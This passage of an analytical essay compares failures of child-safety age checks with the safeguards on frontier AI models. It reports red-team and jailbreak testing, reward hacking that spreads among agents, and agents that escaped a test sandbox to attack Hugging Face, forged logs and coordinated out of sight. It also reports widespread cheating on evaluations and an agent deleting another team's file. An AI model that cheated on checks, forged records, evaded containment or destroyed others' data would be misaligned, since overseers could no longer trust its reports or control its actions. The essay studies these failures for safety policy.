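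In October, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Australia's High Court heard challenges to the law itself in November (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in its first year (iTnews, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*), but this figure is also a count of accounts.

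### The dispute over age checks

The main civil-liberties objection to age assurance is that a service can't identify the children among its users without learning something about the adults. Better technology has not removed this objection. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many British adults will have to prove their age when the under-16 ban begins.

Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) considers how a social media ban could work. Geist (2026), in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip*, calls the assessment the most candid regulatory account of such a ban so far. Geist, a Canadian law professor, is worried about a similar bill in Canada, which the government plans to bring into force before the body that would set its privacy standards exists.

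Ofcom found four methods that could establish whether someone is 16: matching a photo ID, digital identity services, checks through a bank, and estimating age from a face. Only facial estimation doesn't depend on documents, but even the best algorithms err by almost two years for teenagers, so a 15-year-old can easily pass for 17. *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, cites trial data in which estimation wrongly passed between 25% and 73% of people under 16, depending on their age group.

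The usual remedy is a "challenge age" above the real limit, as when a shop asks for identification from anyone who looks under 25. For a limit of 16, Ofcom thinks the challenge age would probably have to be over 18. Many 16- and 17-year-olds would then need photo ID, which some don't have, to join services they can legally use. Ofcom also rejected a parent's word as proof of age, because some parents give a false age to help their child get in. Parental consent, the oldest protection in the table, is therefore weakest where the parent disagrees with the rule.

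Storing identity documents is dangerous. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photographs, which the supplier had used to review age appeals. Adults seem to know about this danger. Estimated daily visits to some 21,000 adult sites in the UK fell by about a third after checks began, and Ofcom thinks reluctance to share personal data is one reason. Some of the missing visitors were presumably children, as the law intended, and others had disguised their location. But many were probably adults who gave up something lawful because they didn't want to identify themselves.

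Young people can also lose access to lawful material. Strict web filters kept them from health sites in 2002, and an age ban excludes teenagers from support groups as well as self-harm forums. In an early Australian survey, about two-thirds of children told eSafety that the restrictions had had no impact on them, and only a small proportion felt less connected or found it harder to communicate. But most children were still using the platforms, so the survey is weak evidence of what a strictly enforced ban would do.

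Ofcom and the ICO reply that companies must obey both the safety law and the privacy law, and should not trade one against the other. A check doesn't have to create a record of the user. Two social media services told Ofcom that they process the user's image only on the user's device, and several pornography sites said that their suppliers send them only a pass or a fail. Another platform generally keeps the data for 72 hours. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a user who uploads a passport can't verify that anyone deleted it. But they show that how much privacy users lose depends heavily on the check's design.

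Supporters of age checks can also point out that companies relied on users to state their birth dates for more than twenty years, and the main result was that children who lied got the adult product. U.S. courts have become more receptive to this argument. The Supreme Court preferred filters to age checks in 2004, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to verify their visitors' ages.

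The objection is strongest when a general service checks every user, and much weaker when it checks only people who ask for adult material. Five of the nine social media services in Ofcom's sample already limit checks in this way, and only a small share of their users have had to complete one. If everyone else gets a version suitable for a teenager, a child gains nothing by lying about a birth date, and an adult who doesn't want to show identification loses only the restricted material. The service still needs a filter that can recognise what to restrict. This approach also can't enforce a ban on under-16s, because the service would have to establish the age of anyone who might be 15.

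## What the record predicts for the safety of frontier models

Some services restrict everyone by default and check only the people who ask for more access. AI developers now restrict frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, in a similar way, withholding help with things like cyberattacks and biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, anyone could use it, but some of its capabilities were restricted. A few organisations that Anthropic already worked with got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those restrictions lifted.

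Separate classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for signs that someone is copying the model by training another one on its answers. If a classifier triggers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic said it was being "deliberately more conservative" at first and expected to divert fewer harmless requests later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

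Most of the diverted requests must be harmless. If one session in 10,000 involved someone dangerous and the classifiers triggered in 4% of sessions, at least 399 of every 400 triggered sessions would be harmless. The web filters of 2002 had the same problem, and a student they wrongly blocked got nothing. A biologist whom Fable 5 diverts still gets an answer from a fairly good model, so overblocking does less harm and Anthropic can set a stricter threshold.

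The child-safety cases suggest five predictions about how safeguards like these will fail.

### Long exchanges

Safeguards that work well in short conversations will probably work less well in long ones, as happened with ChatGPT and Kumma, because a user has more time to approach a forbidden subject gradually.

Anthropic's results loosely fit this pattern. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known techniques for getting past safeguards, and the model complied with none. In a harder internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Anthropic claims only that Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than its earlier models did. The tasks were mostly simple, and the company had seen no successful attack on more realistic ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far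 Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Part of this effect may come from the number of attempts rather than the length of a conversation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a public contest from November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, trying to break the safeguards of various models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The most resistant model failed 0.3% of the time, which would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success in 231 tries if attempts were independent. But only 1,179 of the participants succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. Skill and patience evidently matter a great deal, so the average rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

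The prediction would be wrong if testers put equally difficult requests to a model early and late in long conversations and found the same failure rate per reply. Fable 5 might show the same rate, because a separate classifier monitors the model and doesn't have to weaken along with it. Anthropic keeps customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which suggests it doesn't expect to catch everything one exchange at a time.

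### Products that other companies build

Protections are likely to weaken when a deployer builds a product on someone else's model, as in the early case of Kumma. The model's maker tests certain configurations, and the deployer then changes the instructions, connects new tools or has several copies of the model work together.

There is less evidence for frontier models. The obvious test would compare a model's failure rate in its maker's own app with its failure rates in a range of other companies' products, but nobody seems to have published one. If the rates were equal, the prediction would be wrong.

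The closest substitute is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, or copies of a model that carry out tasks autonomously. Reward hacking is cheating on a task in a way that passes an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and if the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model maker that tested one agent at a time would have missed most of this cheating. These were experiments, not commercial products, but whoever builds a product decides whether its agents can see each other's work.

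Some protections are also separate from the model, so a deployer may not get them. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and described the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With all of OpenAI's safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. With the separate biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier models had refused all such requests without classifiers. Ordinary users would not have noticed the difference, but developers may switch classifiers off for trusted customers, who would have received a model that rarely refused these requests.

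Safety rankings change with the hazard, so a deployer can't solve this by choosing the "safest" model. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's tests but were among the best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Ignoring those instructions matters more for a product that handles email from strangers.

### Who finds the failures

As in the child-safety cases, outsiders will probably find many failures before the maker does, because they far outnumber the maker's staff and use the product in ways the maker did not plan for.

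Before Fable 5's launch, governments, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of them, and the US government restricted the model on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor because weaker models could identify the same software flaws. That seems a good argument about the danger, but it was still Amazon's researchers, not the pre-launch testers, who found the gap.

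A more serious failure came in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI noticed the attack more than a week after it began, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究模型失控入侵Hugging Face 智能体自组织作弊窃取系统权限* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

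Users also find failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the AI model that sorted them rated nearly 80% as minor or negligible. Like the AI Incident Database, the collection is better for learning what kinds of failure exist than how common they are.

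Developers do sometimes find and report problems themselves, which counts against the prediction. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, and that the company blocked them voluntarily. A developer may also be the first to find a failure without being the first to publish it. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months before disclosing it. The prediction would fail if dated internal records showed that developers had already found most of the serious failures that outsiders later reported, but the public can't currently see those records.

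### What a repair covers

Companies will probably fix the reported example more reliably than the wider class of failures it belongs to, because the example is what they can reproduce and what a journalist or an official will try again. After PIRG's reports, Kumma improved, but Alilo's talking bunny failed the same kind of test a second time.

Anthropic trained a new classifier after the Amazon report and says it blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases. That figure is impressive but covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a different one with the same purpose. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, a drawback that is broader than the benefit Anthropic measured.

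OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra quickly. SecureBio reported the missing refusals on 30 October and had new versions to test by 6 November, including one that refused every request in the same test with the classifiers off. Repeating the test can't show whether the improvement is general or covers little beyond the test.

A better test would use new requests of the same type, written by people who had never seen the original report. If the repaired safeguard stopped as many of these as it did of the old ones, the prediction would be wrong. Vaid's experiments with agents come close to this test and support the prediction. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work, so dealing with one cheat does not stop agents from cheating on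 other problems.

Testers also have to keep repeating their tests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers for a month in late 2026. Most hardly changed, but the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change helps biologists, but it also means that a report written at launch can be badly out of date within weeks, whether the model has become more or less permissive.

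### Knowing who the user is

A limit on who may use a model will probably work only as well as the developer knows who its users are. Instagram's protections for teenagers fail when a 14-year-old claims to be 20, and limits based on nationality or profession have the same problem when users lie about those.

In June 2026, the government barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July. Mythos 5 came back sooner for a set of American organisations, which the government approved on 26 June. It is much easier to restore access for a short list of known organisations than to check the nationality of every user in a large public.

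An audit would count against the prediction if it found that hardly any ineligible users had gained access to a widely available model that relied on what users said about themselves. The prediction may also be too optimistic. The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were scientists, whom a credential check would let through. Knowing someone's profession doesn't reveal what they intend to do, so other safeguards would still be needed even if identity checks were perfect.

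### Where the comparison breaks down

Frontier models differ from earlier consumer technologies in several ways, some of which may make child-safety filtering failures less likely and others more likely.

Developers test frontier models for severe hazards before release, which is reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the model's ability to improve AI systems. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its public release and found a fault, which OpenAI corrected. Nobody is known to have done similar testing for My AI or Kumma. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Withholding a flagship model is much more expensive than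 postponing ChatGPT's erotic mode.

Developers who rely on testing before release assume that the danger starts at release. A toymaker can test a talking bear in its office for a month without endangering any child, but a frontier model can cause harm during testing. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI was testing it at the time. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents have also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

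Catastrophic harms are also rarer than unsuitable content, and harder to observe. A parent who hears a toy say something awful can record it, but someone who gets useful help with a weapon will keep quiet. The child-safety record is therefore alarming, because companies missed failures that were common and easy to see. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in a million requests, a tester would need to run about three million requests without a failure, all resembling those of real attackers. However, a person with dangerous instructions still needs materials, skill and time, and may fail or be caught before causing harm, whereas an explicit answer harms a child as soon as the child hears it.

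The most alarming difference is that a catastrophe would allow no second attempt. Nearly every repair in the six child-safety cases came after a child had met the failure or a tester had publicised it. Waiting for failures in this way protects children badly and cannot prevent a catastrophe. Frontier developers have had some warnings that did limited damage. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview with one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, opens with the quotation "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Whether the companies learn from such warnings matters more than how well they make repairs after a disaster.

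Meta objected that test accounts don't behave like ordinary teenagers. That objection would be much weaker for a model that could help with a cyberattack, because attackers will look for weaknesses as hard as any tester, and for longer. High failure rates in adversarial tests are therefore better evidence about frontier models than they were about Instagram or talking toys, and so more alarming.

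Models also misbehave in ways no user asked for. Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and what happened in July can be described without settling what, if anything, a model wants. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the software that scored them. According to Huxiu, they worked out how to forge logs, about 7% of their tool calls involved some fabrication, and very few agents considered telling a human.

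The child-safety record is mostly irrelevant to the safety of frontier models. YouTube's filter was often wrong, but it never altered its own test results. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It warns that cheating can invalidate the results, because a model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited the test. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

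Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
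| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. Even so, cheating rates that range from under 1% to over 60% can't differ only by chance. Frequent cheating is evidently avoidable in today's models. In the table, newer models from Anthropic and Google cheat less than their older ones, while Grok 4.7 still cheated in half its runs. That looks like the pattern in children's products, where a company sometimes learned from its own failures and its competitors often didn't.

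*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) states its concern in the title, and Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That is a reason to be concerned about the models at the bottom of the table. But a score as low as 0.8% doesn't show that a model is safe with a power grid, because high-stakes situations may differ from a storage clean-up in ways the scenarios don't cover.

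### Incident reports and auditors

Several new arrangements could give frontier AI part of what accident investigators give aviation.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and the European Union's AI Act both require companies to report some incidents to the authorities. McGregor points out that these duties cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that in June 2026 there was no infrastructure for collecting, analysing and distributing such reports on a large scale. A reporting system limited to disasters would miss incidents like the penny challenge, which hurt nobody but was one of the most instructive failures of voice assistants. Unless the reports are circulated, they help the regulator but not other companies.

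H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, is more ambitious. It would define relevant events, from vulnerabilities and near-harmless faults to catastrophes, and create a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary steps. McGregor supports the approach but expects a hard political fight over the terms and thresholds. Definitions determine what a company has to count. Snap's low figure for My AI's violations, for example, depended on rules that Snap had written.

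The executive branch has moved faster, with less basis in law. In October the Trump administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce controls to stop models getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which sounds like a response to the Hugging Face attack. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31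 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that all of this is voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it little to look at and still keep its promise. The yearly audits in Meta's settlement with the states would be harder to avoid because a court would have approved the settlement.

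How much an auditor can achieve depends on access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let investigators from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, work on site for six days within a narrow scope. The logs were so large that the investigators had to rely on AI to get through them. Even so, according to Huxiu, their report was more detailed than OpenAI's own 38-page report, which played down important facts. A permanent auditor with full access to the logs could add much more. For instance, it could check when a company learned of each failure and try new variations on an old fault after the company has declared it fixed.

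Auditors and governments also need an agreed way to judge how bad a failure is. In June the US government restricted Fable 5 with a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no details of its concern. Anthropic objected that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release anything, because perfect resistance doesn't currently seem possible. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it is much the same as the one made against California's vetoed chatbot bill.

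Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The scale would have helped in June, but all four criteria are designed for cases where a person is trying to misuse the model. It would be of little use for assessing agents that attack another company without being told to.

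Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House has its own framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't compare an auditor's findings with the government's standard. Companies also have a reason to prefer private findings, because McGregor's point about liability applies to auditors' findings too. A company that chooses its own auditor can also choose how much to ask for in writing.
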